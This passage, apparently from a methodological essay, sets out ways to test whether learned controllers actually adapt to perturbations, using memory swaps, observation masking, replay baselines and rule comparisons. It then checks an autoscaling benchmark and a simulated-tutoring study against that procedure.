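| Cue reader | 1 | 1 | 41 | 1,398,101 | 9 |

Each controller has its own pattern of results. For example, erasing the memory harms only the sign-reversing rule, and removing the extra field harms only the cue reader. Here the scores alone are enough to identify the cue reader, since no observation-only controller can average 2 or less over the two signs. They wouldn't be enough on a plant too complicated to solve by hand, because that limit would be unknown.

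### Erasing and swapping memory

To test a network's memory, the tester resets its recurrent state or empties its window of past observations mid-episode. If the score falls only in perturbed episodes, the memory probably carries information about the change. If it falls just as much in normal episodes, the memory may hold information the network always needs, such as velocity. If the score doesn't fall at all, the network isn't using its history to detect the change.

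Swapping memories between episodes is a better test than erasing them, because a network with an erased memory may fail only because it never had an empty memory mid-episode during training. Suppose the point is at rest in a reversed episode, the sign-reversing controller has already found the right sign, and a shove moves x to 1. With its own memory or one from another reversed episode, the controller moves the point straight back to 0. With a memory from a normal episode, it pushes the wrong way and sends the point to 2, which adds 4 to the cost. An error in the predicted direction is much stronger evidence that the memory holds the sign than a general drop in score.

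Researchers can also compare networks with and without memory. *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities* (Battaje, Bernhard and colleagues, 2026) did so on a simulated robot that must keep a fixed distance from a target. The robot senses its own velocity and the target's direction and apparent size, but not the distance, so it has to move to work out the distance. Moving sideways changes the direction of a near target more than that of a far one, and moving closer makes a near target appear to grow faster.

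Their own controller, AICON, is designed rather than learned. It combines those two effects with simple assumptions about motion and keeps a running estimate d̂ of the distance, with variance σ². At each step it adjusts the motor command to reduce the expected squared error,

E[(d − d*)²] = (d̂ − d*)² + σ²,

where d* is the desired distance. Because σ² is part of the cost, the robot sometimes moves just to see better.

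AICON had four baselines. Two were hand-written policies. One of these, Fixed-Strategy, used the same four physical relationships as AICON but followed a fixed formula for exploring and approaching. The other two baselines were networks trained with PPO on stationary targets, one feed-forward and one recurrent.

With a stationary target, every controller settled. When the target moved, AICON kept its error low while Fixed-Strategy levelled off at a higher error, although both estimated the distance accurately. Their difference in error therefore comes from how they select actions, not from the accuracy of their distance estimates. The feed-forward network dropped to Fixed-Strategy's level, and the recurrent network eventually matched AICON.

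Memory seems to have helped the recurrent network, but that network also had about 2,000 weights, against 870. Erasing its memory during a run would separate the two explanations, because the number of weights would stay the same. The moving target was also less of a surprise than it sounds, because AICON's estimator tracks the target's velocity and Battaje and colleagues validated the networks on both stationary and moving targets. That validation may have influenced which networks they chose.

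### Masking one observation at a time

If hiding an observation makes no difference, the controller wasn't using it or could get the same information elsewhere. If the score drops, the controller depends on that observation somehow. The most informative outcome is a change in behaviour that fits the remaining information. When Battaje and colleagues removed the sideways effect from AICON's model, the robot began to move towards and away from the target. When they removed the other effect, it moved sideways. Nobody had designed these shifts, and varying the target's size also caused them.

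The best-known masking results for learned controllers concern vision-language-action (VLA) models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models under seven kinds of perturbation. Rewording the instructions lowered the success rate by 25 percentage points on average, less than any other perturbation except new backgrounds. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%.

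The models passed much of the rewording test by ignoring the instructions. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success hardly changed on one of the four task suites and dropped significantly only on the suite of long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

The camera results are harder to interpret. With the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes, using the camera on the robot's wrist. With every camera black, success was close to zero. Fei and colleagues conclude that some models replay memorised movements instead of relying on visual feedback, but pure replay would still work with every camera black. A model that recognises the scene from the images and then runs a stored movement would fit both findings.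 So would a model that does rely on visual feedback, because black images are also unlike anything in training.

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, built a policy that receives a list of object positions alongside its images. When they shuffled the positions among the objects and left the images unchanged, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% over 200 episodes. The policy clearly uses the positions, though this result comes from one training run of a company's own system.

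Masking can also reveal that a controller relies on a cue specific to the test. The camera perturbation in LIBERO-Plus moves the main camera but not the one on the wrist. Under it, OpenVLA-OFT had a 59.7% success rate, while a version without the wrist camera had 16.8%. Using the wrist view is legitimate if the real fault would leave it unchanged, but then the score doesn't show that the model can cope with a new viewpoint. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) masks the wrist camera in training and testing for this reason. Camera shifts remain a weak point even for newer models with high overall scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall and 60.9% under camera shifts. The gap between categories doesn't identify the cause, because the categories differ in difficulty, as *RoboSeed* (2026) warns about its own similar results.

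### Replays and unfamiliar starting states

Testers can also use the replay baseline to investigate why a controller won under a perturbation. If the replay scores as well as the live controller, feedback didn't produce the win. This happens with the cautious controller in the table, where the two scores are 12.1 and 12.2. If the live controller does much better, it changed its behaviour usefully, but testers can't tell from the replay how it did so, because inference, the threshold rule and the extra data field all produce the same result of 41.

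Testing from a new starting state can distinguish between some of these explanations. It also shows whether the network has memorised one route, which a replay from the usual start would not reveal because the network would reproduce that route perfectly.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points for covering line segments on a board. They trained it from the game's fixed start, then tested it in two types of unfamiliar state. The first were states that a different player could reach, which they produced with random moves, other trained agents and human play. The second were slightly altered boards that no play could produce from the fixed start. In one example, they filled in a single segment before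 the game began. This brought the player closer to finishing, but the network's reward fell by about a factor of ten. In the worst conditions, the network mostly stood still.

Witty and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each kind of altered board. These specialists earned 77% of the normal reward on boards with filled segments and 90% from random starting positions, so neither change made the game unwinnable. With enemies removed, the specialist earned only 14%, so a low score there is much weaker evidence against an agent. Starting each training episode with 50 random moves almost doubled the reward on the altered boards. The networks are old, but the method needs only a simulator whose state can be edited.

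### Comparing the controller with a rule

A learned controller may have learned a rule that someone could have written. To check, the tester applies the rule to the states that the network visited and measures how much the rule's actions differ from the network's.

Kiatos, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Reinforcement Learning Pushing Policies via Heuristic Rules*, did this for a robot finger that has to push an object clear of surrounding clutter. One rule pushes the object towards the emptiest part of the whole table, and the other considers only the area around the object. If the network pushes at angle θ_p and the rule would have pushed at θ_h, the error is

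e = ½(1 − cos(θ_h − θ_p)),

which is 0 for the same direction, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for opposite directions.

To decide what counts as a small error, Kiatos and colleagues trained two more networks, one with a penalty for departing from the local rule and one with a penalty for departing from the global rule. The ordinary network's errors relative to the local rule had about the same distribution as those of the network trained to follow that rule, but its errors relative to the global rule were larger than those of the network trained to follow that one. They conclude that the ordinary network had learned something closer to the local rule.

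But the ordinary network, though it resembled the local rule, succeeded in only 89.1% of scenes, compared with 97.9% for the global rule and 98.8% for the local rule. (These can't be exact shares of the 200 test scenes, so the paper must have counted slightly differently somewhere.) An average angle can't show whether the few disagreements are harmless or decisive. On the small plant, in the states that the sign-reversing rule visits during a reversed episode, the plain rule agrees with it on nine of the ten pushes. The tenth push accounts for the difference between a cost of 5 and one of 1,398,101. A tester can measure how much disagreements matter by letting the rule take over only in the states where it disagrees with the learned controller.

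If none of the existing rules fits, the tester can write one from the network's behaviour. The tester records states and actions in the training conditions, fits a short rule with few constants, checks its predictions on fresh recordings, and runs it in the hidden test alongside the other controllers. Coding agents, which already write competitive heuristics, could do much of this work. The rule's score in the hidden test matters more than how well it predicts single actions, because small errors can add up over an episode.

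If the fitted rule matches the network's performance, the claim that no simple rule can do so is false for that test. If it falls short, the network may be doing something more complicated, or the fit may be bad. A fitted rule can also match the recorded behaviour while using a different mechanism. In normal and reversed episodes that start at 1, the sign-reversing controller visits only positions 1, 2 and 0, where it pushes by −1, +2 and 0 respectively. The threshold rule reproduces all of those pushes without any memory and is a much shorter program. The recordings therefore need varied starting states so that the tester can distinguish the two mechanisms.

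### A change that matters beside one that does not

A controller that understands its task should change its behavior when a perturbation changes the right action, and otherwise continue as before. If a test includes only perturbations that leave the right action unchanged, controllers that ignore all perturbations will also do well.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change on VLA models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO. They changed the objects' appearance or reworded the instruction, which leaves the required movement roughly the same. They also moved the objects or changed the task, which requires a new movement. The table gives success rates from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) for π0.5, the strongest model in the original study, and for a newer model.

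| Model | New appearance | New wording | Objects moved | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| Newer reasoning model | 60.2% | 73.3% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

The older model wins easily on the changes that don't matter but loses badly on the rest. Two weaker models in the original study, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units. Zhou and colleagues also watched the robots, which reached for where a bottle had been after someone had removed it, and made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. These observations come from a few tasks, but they are stronger evidence of memorised movement than the scores alone, because a robot that sees the moved object but can't reach it would also score zero.

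Singh and Kanjilal have since weakened one part of this result. They report that the usual test software gave the model the old instruction while grading it on the new task, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would fail. With the correct instruction, π0.5's success rate on new tasks was 26% rather than 1%. That is still poor, and the error doesn't affect the tests with moved objects, where the instruction stays the same.

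Newer models have also narrowed the gap. Over the tests with moved objects and new tasks, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45.0% for its own model and between 0.3% and 11.0% for five earlier ones. Singh and Kanjilal report 55% for their model, which they trained on more than 130,000 generated demonstrations. Nearly all of these had the objects in new places, so moved objects were a familiar change for their model and a less familiar one for π0.5. Its win shows that varied training removes the memorised movements, but it isn't evidence about unfamiliar kinds of change.

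Xu (2026) ran a more careful version of the paired test in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*. Xu made containers heavier (a milk carton went from 32 to 309 grams, for example) and signalled the change by asking for the "full carton of milk". In two controls, Xu kept the original weight and asked for the "carton of milk" or the "empty carton of milk". For open containers such as mugs, the instruction stayed the same and the picture showed the contents.

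Xu then compared the ten commands that follow the robot's grip on the object, using the ratio

R = (average distance between changed and original episodes) / (average distance between episodes of the same kind).

If R is about 1, the change moved the robot's actions no more than chance does. Most of the six models had ratios close to 1. VLA-JEPA's success rate fell by less than ten points with either type of signal, and its ratio on the sealed containers was 1.01. It handled the extra weight there without adapting to it, so this is a case where a fixed behavior happened to work.

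The controls make this study convincing. SmolVLA's success fell from 71% to 12% on the heavier sealed containers, and it lifted them more slowly, as a person would. It was reacting to the unfamiliar phrase in the instruction, because it also slowed down when the instruction called the container empty, and rewording alone reduced success by nearly as much. Without these controls, SmolVLA would have seemed to notice the weight and cope badly with it. When the contents were visible, two other models lifted the heavier objects faster, whereas people lift them more slowly.

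An R of 1 isn't always a fault. If one lift works for both weights, the controller doesn't need to adapt. To show that a controller can't adapt, the tester needs a change that makes the old action fail but leaves another action that works.

### Does the mechanism matter if performance holds?

An engineer may object that if the robot stays on its feet, it doesn't matter whether it inferred the fault or was just walking carefully.

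For many purposes the engineer is right. Claiming that the learned controller scores higher under the tested perturbations doesn't require knowing why it won, and neither does deciding to install it where it will face only those perturbations, at roughly the tested strengths. Cautious behavior is a good solution there, and so is ignoring a noisy sensor the controller doesn't need, as SAC does. The exception is a controller that relies on a cue present only in the test, because its performance won't hold once the cue is gone.

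The objection fails when someone uses the result to predict behaviour under an untested family of perturbations. Running more episodes that start at 1 would never distinguish the sign-reversing rule from the threshold rule. Someone would have needed to know the mechanism to predict that the threshold rule fails when the point starts at 3.

Knowing how a controller works can also help predict real failures. AICON behaved appropriately in 16 of 17 scenarios, although Battaje and colleagues updated its model by hand for many of them. It failed when the robot controlled its acceleration but couldn't measure its velocity. Anyone who knows what AICON relies on can predict this failure, because adding up accelerations gives only changes in velocity, not the starting velocity. The evidence from RageVLA is weaker. Its training varied positions, backgrounds and wording but not colours or textures,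 and its lowest score came from a test with altered objects.

A diagnosis can be wrong, so a direct test is better when the next family of perturbations is easy to simulate. The tester should write down what the diagnosis predicts before running the simulation. For example, a network that infers reversals through its memory should still cope when the point starts at 3, and if it doesn't, that explanation is wrong.

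## Two published comparisons checked against the procedure

The first example, the autoscaling benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares a one-line rule with six learning algorithms. A second study tests learned and rule-based tutors on simulated students. The results in both papers mostly favour the rule, so neither group had the usual reason to choose a weak rule for comparison. The same checks still change which conclusions each paper supports, sometimes to the network's advantage.

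### The autoscaling benchmark

The controllers in the benchmark run a web service on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts and stops copies of a program across many machines. Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds, for 50,000 decisions per run, or about 208 simulated hours. The training traffic, called "variable", drifted randomly between 30 and 250 requests per minute.

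They then tested the networks, without retraining, on that pattern and five others for one simulated hour, or 240 decisions. Constant traffic stays near 100 requests per minute, periodic traffic swings between 50 and 200, and bursty traffic has random spikes of up to 300. Ramp traffic climbs from 50 to 250, and flash traffic jumps from 80 to 240 and back. A violation occurs when responses are too slow or more than 5% of requests fail.

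The table gives average violations, and costs as multiples of the rule's cost, for the two strongest algorithms and the two baselines.

| Traffic | Violations: rule | Random | PPO | SAC | Cost: random | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.68 | 1.41 | 1.64 |
| Periodic | 0.0 | 152.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.36 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Variable | 10.8 | 115.7 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 1.84 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
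| Bursty | 30.0 | 33.4 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 2.36 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| Ramp | 0.0 | 216.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.79 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Flash | 15.0 | 68.8 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 2.81 | 1.43 | 1.86 |

On bursty traffic, the rule and the random policy have similar numbers of violations. The random policy keeps its violations to 33.4 by running more than five copies on average, at over twice the rule's cost. On periodic and ramp traffic, the rule has no violations and the random policy has hundreds, so the rule is clearly useful there.

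Three of the paper's claims don't match its own results:

- The abstract says the rule trails the best learned agents on flash traffic. It has the fewest violations there of any controller in the study, and it costs less than PPO and SAC.
- The paper gives the rule the lowest cost on all six patterns, among controllers with fewer than 100 violations. On constant traffic, the DDPG networks ran a single copy for half the rule's cost and had 0.9 violations, well within that limit.
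- The paper says algorithms with discrete actions have one to two orders of magnitude fewer violations than those with continuous ones. That describes TD3 and DDPG. SAC also has continuous actions, and it had the fewest violations on both variable and bursty traffic.

The units are also wrong somewhere. Several violation counts exceed the 240 decisions in an episode, and DDPG reaches 988.6 on ramp traffic. At the stated price of $0.01 per copy per decision, an hour should cost at least $2.40, yet the reported costs are fractions of a cent. The absolute figures are therefore unusable, but the ratios seem safe, because dividing the rule's cost by the cost of a single copy gives 1.9 to 3.0, close to the average of 2.0 to 3.0 copies that the paper reports for the rule.

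### What five seeds can support

Calculating a confidence interval requires the spread between seeds, but the paper doesn't define its ± figures precisely. The TD3 results show that they are sample standard deviations. Three of the five TD3 networks evidently ran one copy and the other two ran about ten, the maximum, and this mix reproduces the printed spreads under that definition. None of the networks therefore ran close to TD3's average of about five copies. With five seeds, a 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.24 standard deviations. Here are the intervals for violations, cut off at zero.

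| Algorithm | Variable (rule: 10.8) | Bursty (rule: 30.0) | Flash (rule: 15.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 to 28.5 | 6.7 to 20.7 | 0 to 41.2 |
| SAC | 0 to 5.0 | 0 to 17.4 | 0 to 49.4 |
| A2C | 0 to 28.5 | 5.3 to 19.5 | 0 to 49.9 |
| DQN | 0 to 69.8 | 3.6 to 31.2 | 0 to 71.9 |

PPO, SAC and A2C beat the rule on bursty traffic. On flash traffic, none of the four learned controllers is reliably better or worse than the rule. On the variable traffic they all trained on, only SAC is reliably better. The intervals are rough because the formula is poorly suited to five skewed values, but the bursty result still holds after a correction for testing PPO on six patterns.

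However, this result covers only one particular hour of bursts. The rule scored exactly the same in all five runs, although the paper describes them as runs with different random noise. Because the spikes are randomly timed, identical scores almost certainly mean that every run used the same spikes. We therefore don't know whether PPO would win on another hour, and five more training seeds wouldn't show us.

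### The rule at another target

PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule but cost 24% more. A lower target for processor load could have raised the rule's cost too, but Zhang and colleagues ran it only at a target of 70%.

Their simulator computes load as 5 + 0.7 × (requests per minute ÷ copies). Holding the load at a target T therefore takes 0.7 × requests ÷ (T − 5) copies, and moving the target from 70 to T multiplies the cost by 65/(T − 5). Setting that factor to 1.24 gives T ≈ 57. The earlier figure of 56 left out the 5% of load that an idle copy uses. The new figure is an estimate from the paper's formula and doesn't appear in the paper. Rounding in the published costs alone means the matching target could be anywhere from about 55 to 59.

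The estimate also ignores that copies come in whole numbers. At a steady 100 requests per minute, the rule keeps two copies at either target. At 80 requests per minute, the change in target raises the number of copies from one to two, and at 300 it raises the number from four to five. Finding the true cost would require a run.

Running the rule at PPO's cost would show whether PPO's advantage on bursty traffic comes only from extra capacity. It does if the rule then has about 14 violations or fewer. For a fair comparison, the rule's target would have to be chosen on the training traffic, where PPO cost 13% more than the rule. That difference suggests a target of about 63.

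Extra capacity may explain PPO's advantage. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to proactive scaling learned from experience, but their generator produces the bursts as Poisson spikes. If the spikes come at a constant average rate, as the term usually implies, the time since the last spike carries no information about the next, so a controller can't anticipate it. The controller can only hold spare capacity at all times, as a rule with a lower target would, or react faster once a spike has begun.

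The networks may well have reacted faster, because they read six signals, including the request rate, while the rule reads only processor load and the number of copies. This difference hardly matters in calm traffic, when the request rate can be worked out from the rule's two numbers. But the load reading stops at 100%, which one copy reaches at about 136 requests per minute. If traffic jumps to 300 requests per minute while one copy is running, the rule takes three decisions to reach four copies, adding one each time. A network that reads the request rate can add two copies at once. A rule that uses the request rate is again one line: one copy for every 75 requests per minute, rounded up.

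### Was the rule calibrated?

Zhang and colleagues call their rule calibrated and say its 70% target follows the default production configuration, but the default in Kubernetes' *Autoscaling* reference is 80%. Unlike the published formula, the real autoscaler acts on the highest recommendation from the past five minutes, according to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* guide, so it keeps extra copies for a while after each spike. The extra copies cost more but would help when spikes come close together. The same guide describes scaling on several measurements at once and using the largest result, so a rule that also reads the request rate would be ordinary practice.

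More seriously, nobody tuned the target on the reward that trained the networks. That reward subtracts 0.01 for each copy at each decision and 1 for each violation. Matching PPO's average number of copies on bursty traffic takes about half a copy more, which lowers the reward by 1.3 over the hour, so the change raises the total reward if it prevents two violations. An optimiser given that reward would probably have moved the target away from 70 quickly. Failing to tune the baseline on the training reward is the first of the three asymmetries that Kunapuli and colleagues found in drone research, in a paper that warns against uncalibrated baselines.

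A small test on a real cluster shows how much the target can matter. In *ScaleBench*, Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026) ran the Kubernetes rule at two targets on an online shop, with traffic scaled from a Wikipedia trace. With the target at 80%, 4.71% of requests took longer than 500 ms, compared with 1.00% at 50%. DAS, which adds and removes copies by a probabilistic rule, had 4.50%, slightly better than the Kubernetes rule at 80% but much worse than the rule at 50%. PBScaler, which uses a learned predictor of violations, had 29.50%, despite running many copies. The ranking is tentative because the test covered one application and one traffic pattern, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The Kubernetes rule also used more copies at 50%, so a fair comparison would have to include their cost.

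### Three copies and no controller

The autoscaling benchmark omits an even simpler baseline, a fixed number of copies. Training traffic peaks at 250 requests per minute, so someone who looked only at that traffic could choose three copies, each handling at most about 83 requests per minute.

With three fixed copies, the bursty test's peak of 300 requests gives each copy 100, the same load the single-copy DDPG networks carried on constant traffic, where they had 0.9 violations. If the number of requests per copy causes violations, three fixed copies should have about one violation or fewer on every pattern. They would cost three times as much as a single copy. On bursty traffic, that is about 6% more than PPO and 11% less than SAC, and it is less than SAC on all six patterns.

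This is also an estimate, based on DDPG's results because the published formula for response times can't explain the violations. The formula gives 466 ms for a single copy handling 300 requests per minute, which is within the 500 ms limit, yet DDPG's single copy had 125 violations on bursty traffic. A further overload penalty must cause them, and the paper mentions one without giving its equation. The run itself would be easy, and if the estimate holds, none of SAC's apparent skill on these six patterns requires observing the traffic.

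Three fixed copies would also compare well with the rule on variable traffic, where they would cost only about 3% more and avoid nearly all of the rule's 10.8 violations. On flash traffic, the rule costs 36% less than three fixed copies but has 15 violations, so the choice depends on how expensive a violation is. The benchmark's service is so small that adapting to traffic saves little, which limits what any comparison on it can show about adaptive control.

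### Tutoring simulated students

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment*, built a simulated course in which an automatic tutor decides how to help each student between lectures and exams. Every lecture or tutoring session moves the student's mastery C of a topic part of the way towards a target:

ΔC = k · (C_target − C),

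where k is larger for more motivated students. The tutor can't see mastery directly and, in the hardest version, can't see motivation either. A separate statistical model estimates both from the student's results.

The reward combines grades, a bonus for passing and the student's free time. Tutoring everyone helps nearly all students pass but wastes the strong students' time. The main rule is to tutor a student until estimated mastery reaches a limit slightly above the pass mark, for instance 85% when passing takes 75%. A fuller version also includes teaching study skills, encouraging students whose motivation seems low, and giving a short quiz when the estimate is uncertain. The learned controller is DQN, a network that estimates the value of each action. The rules and DQN use the same estimates of the student, which is a strength of the study.

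Jiang and colleagues also ran two controllers that ignore the student, one that never intervenes and one that always tutors. The table shows average rewards for different weights on free time, in a one-topic course where the tutor sees everything. Jiang and colleagues trained DQN for each weight.

| Weight on free time | Never intervene | Always tutor | DQN | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.959 | 0.940 | 0.941 |
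| 0.002 | 0.830 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.954 |
| 0.005 | 0.855 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| 0.02 | 0.994 | 1.017 | 1.067 | 1.067 |
| 0.05 | 1.309 | 1.106 | 1.318 | 1.255 |

Always tutoring beats both DQN and the rule when free time counts for little. When free time counts for a lot, never intervening beats the rule and comes within 0.01 of DQN. Responding to the student has a clear advantage only between these extremes, where DQN and the rule perform equally well.

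DQN beats the rule by a large margin only at the highest weight, where the rule was untuned. The network was retrained for that weight, but the paper describes no change to the rule's limit. Stopping nearer the pass mark would save time, so the comparison lacks a rule with a lower limit, much as the autoscaling comparison lacks the 57% target.

The paper concludes that RL shows no significant benefit over well-designed rules, but it reports no significance test, and its ± figures can't substitute for one. At a weight of 0.02, the ± is 0.009 for DQN and 0.044 for the rule, which makes the network look far more consistent. But 2.3% of DQN's students failed. If the pass bonus is 0.6, the paper's example value, those failures alone would give a spread of about 0.09 between students, so the two ± figures must measure different things.

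DQN did better on a harder course with four topics, where it earned 0.03 to 0.05 more reward than the rule under all four exam schedules. With a final exam only, it scored 1.078, against 1.024 for the rule and 1.010 for a random policy. Its pass rate was lower, 97.4% against 99.7%, and Jiang and colleagues say they prefer the higher pass rate when rewards are similar. But these rewards aren't very similar, and the reward already includes a bonus for passing. DQN therefore beat the rule in this experiment on the objective set for both controllers.

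### Why the learned tutor failed under shift

For the robustness test, Jiang and colleagues changed the mix of students without retraining. A typical class is mostly average students. The harder classes contain only strong students, who nearly always pass without help, and weak students, who nearly always fail without it. The table gives reward and pass rate with mastery and motivation both hidden. The last row comes from an earlier experiment in the same paper.

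| Controller | Typical class | Half strong, half weak | One quarter strong, rest weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, trained on the typical class | 1.064, 96.4% | 0.899, 71.4% | 0.804, 58.2% |
| DQN, trained on the half-and-half class | 1.028, 99.9% | 1.020, 99.5% | 1.010, 99.0% |
| Rule, student model from the typical class | 1.059, 99.6% | 1.011, 99.6% | 1.000, 98.6% |
| Always tutor | 1.015, 99.7% | 0.990, 97.4% | not run |

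The paper calls DQN more brittle than the rule. The first row fits that description, but the second doesn't, because the network trained on the half-and-half class performed adequately on all three classes and beat the typical-class rule on both harder ones. So the failure is specific to a network trained on few weak students, which is the exposure problem from the section on hidden perturbations.

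The pass rates also show whom the first network failed. If strong students pass at a rate s and weak ones at a rate w, whatever class they are in, then

0.5s + 0.5w = 0.714 and 0.25s + 0.75w = 0.582,

which gives s ≈ 0.98 and w ≈ 0.45. Strong students did as well as they do with no help at all. Fewer than half of the weak students passed, compared with about 4% if nobody intervenes and 94% if the tutor always tutors. The network did help them, but far too little.

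Jiang and colleagues swapped parts to find the fault. When they kept the failing network but gave it a student model from the half-and-half class, the pass rate on that class stayed at about 70%. When they kept the original student model and replaced the network, the pass rate rose to 99.0%. The fault was therefore in the network's choice of actions, and the estimates it received were good enough. The researchers observe that DQN tends to collect the reward for free time first, whereas the rule tutors first and stops once the student seems safe. Tutoring first is safer when students turn out weaker than expected, and always tutoring is safer still. It too beats the failing network on the half-and-half class, without observing anything.

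The rule had an extra advantage in this test because it could quiz students. The DQN scores match those of the DQN version that couldn't. Nobody tested the rule without quizzes, or DQN with them, on a class DQN hadn't trained for. The effect of this difference is hard to guess, since quizzes seem to have made DQN worse in several other experiments.

That last result suggests poor training. With everything visible and a typical class, the version of DQN with the most actions scored 0.957, and the version without quizzes scored 1.061. The first version could have matched the second by never using its extra actions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that training was unstable and that the networks probably needed more tuning and more time. They chose among training stages using a measure that combined rewards and pass rate, and they reported the best result for each version. They don't give the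 number of training runs, so a reader can't tell how much luck contributed to those results.

The paper lists separate results for a rule "policy" from each class, although the rule as described doesn't train. On typical students with the same student model, one version scores 1.059 and the other 1.020. That gap is larger than most of the differences between DQN and the rule on this course, and the paper doesn't explain it.

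### Which checks each study passes

"Partly" in the table means that the study made the check in only some experiments or left a clear gap in it.

| Check | Zhang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Varied perturbations | Pass: five new traffic patterns | Partly: only the mix of students changes |
| Perturbed task is solvable | Pass: two TD3 networks had no violations | Pass: a network trained on the harder class passed 99.5% |
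| No message about the change | Pass | Pass |
| Equal information | Partly: only the networks read the request rate | Partly: same estimates, but only the rule could quiz under shift |
| Rule tuned on the networks' objective | Fail: one target | Fail: limit set by hand |
| Learned controllers well trained | Partly: short training, and DDPG collapsed to one copy | Fail: unstable, and extra actions made it worse |
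| Random baseline | Pass | Partly: four-topic course only |
| Fixed or do-nothing baseline | Fail | Partly: missing from the shift test |
| Enough seeds, with uncertainty | Partly: five training seeds, apparently one hour of traffic per pattern | Fail: best results, number of runs not given |
| Trade-off between objectives | Fail: one setting per controller | Partly: varied for DQN, not for the rule |
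| Claims match the tables | Partly: wrong on flash traffic | Partly: DQN earned more on the four-topic course |
| Cause of the result tested | Fail | Partly: swapped the network and the student model |
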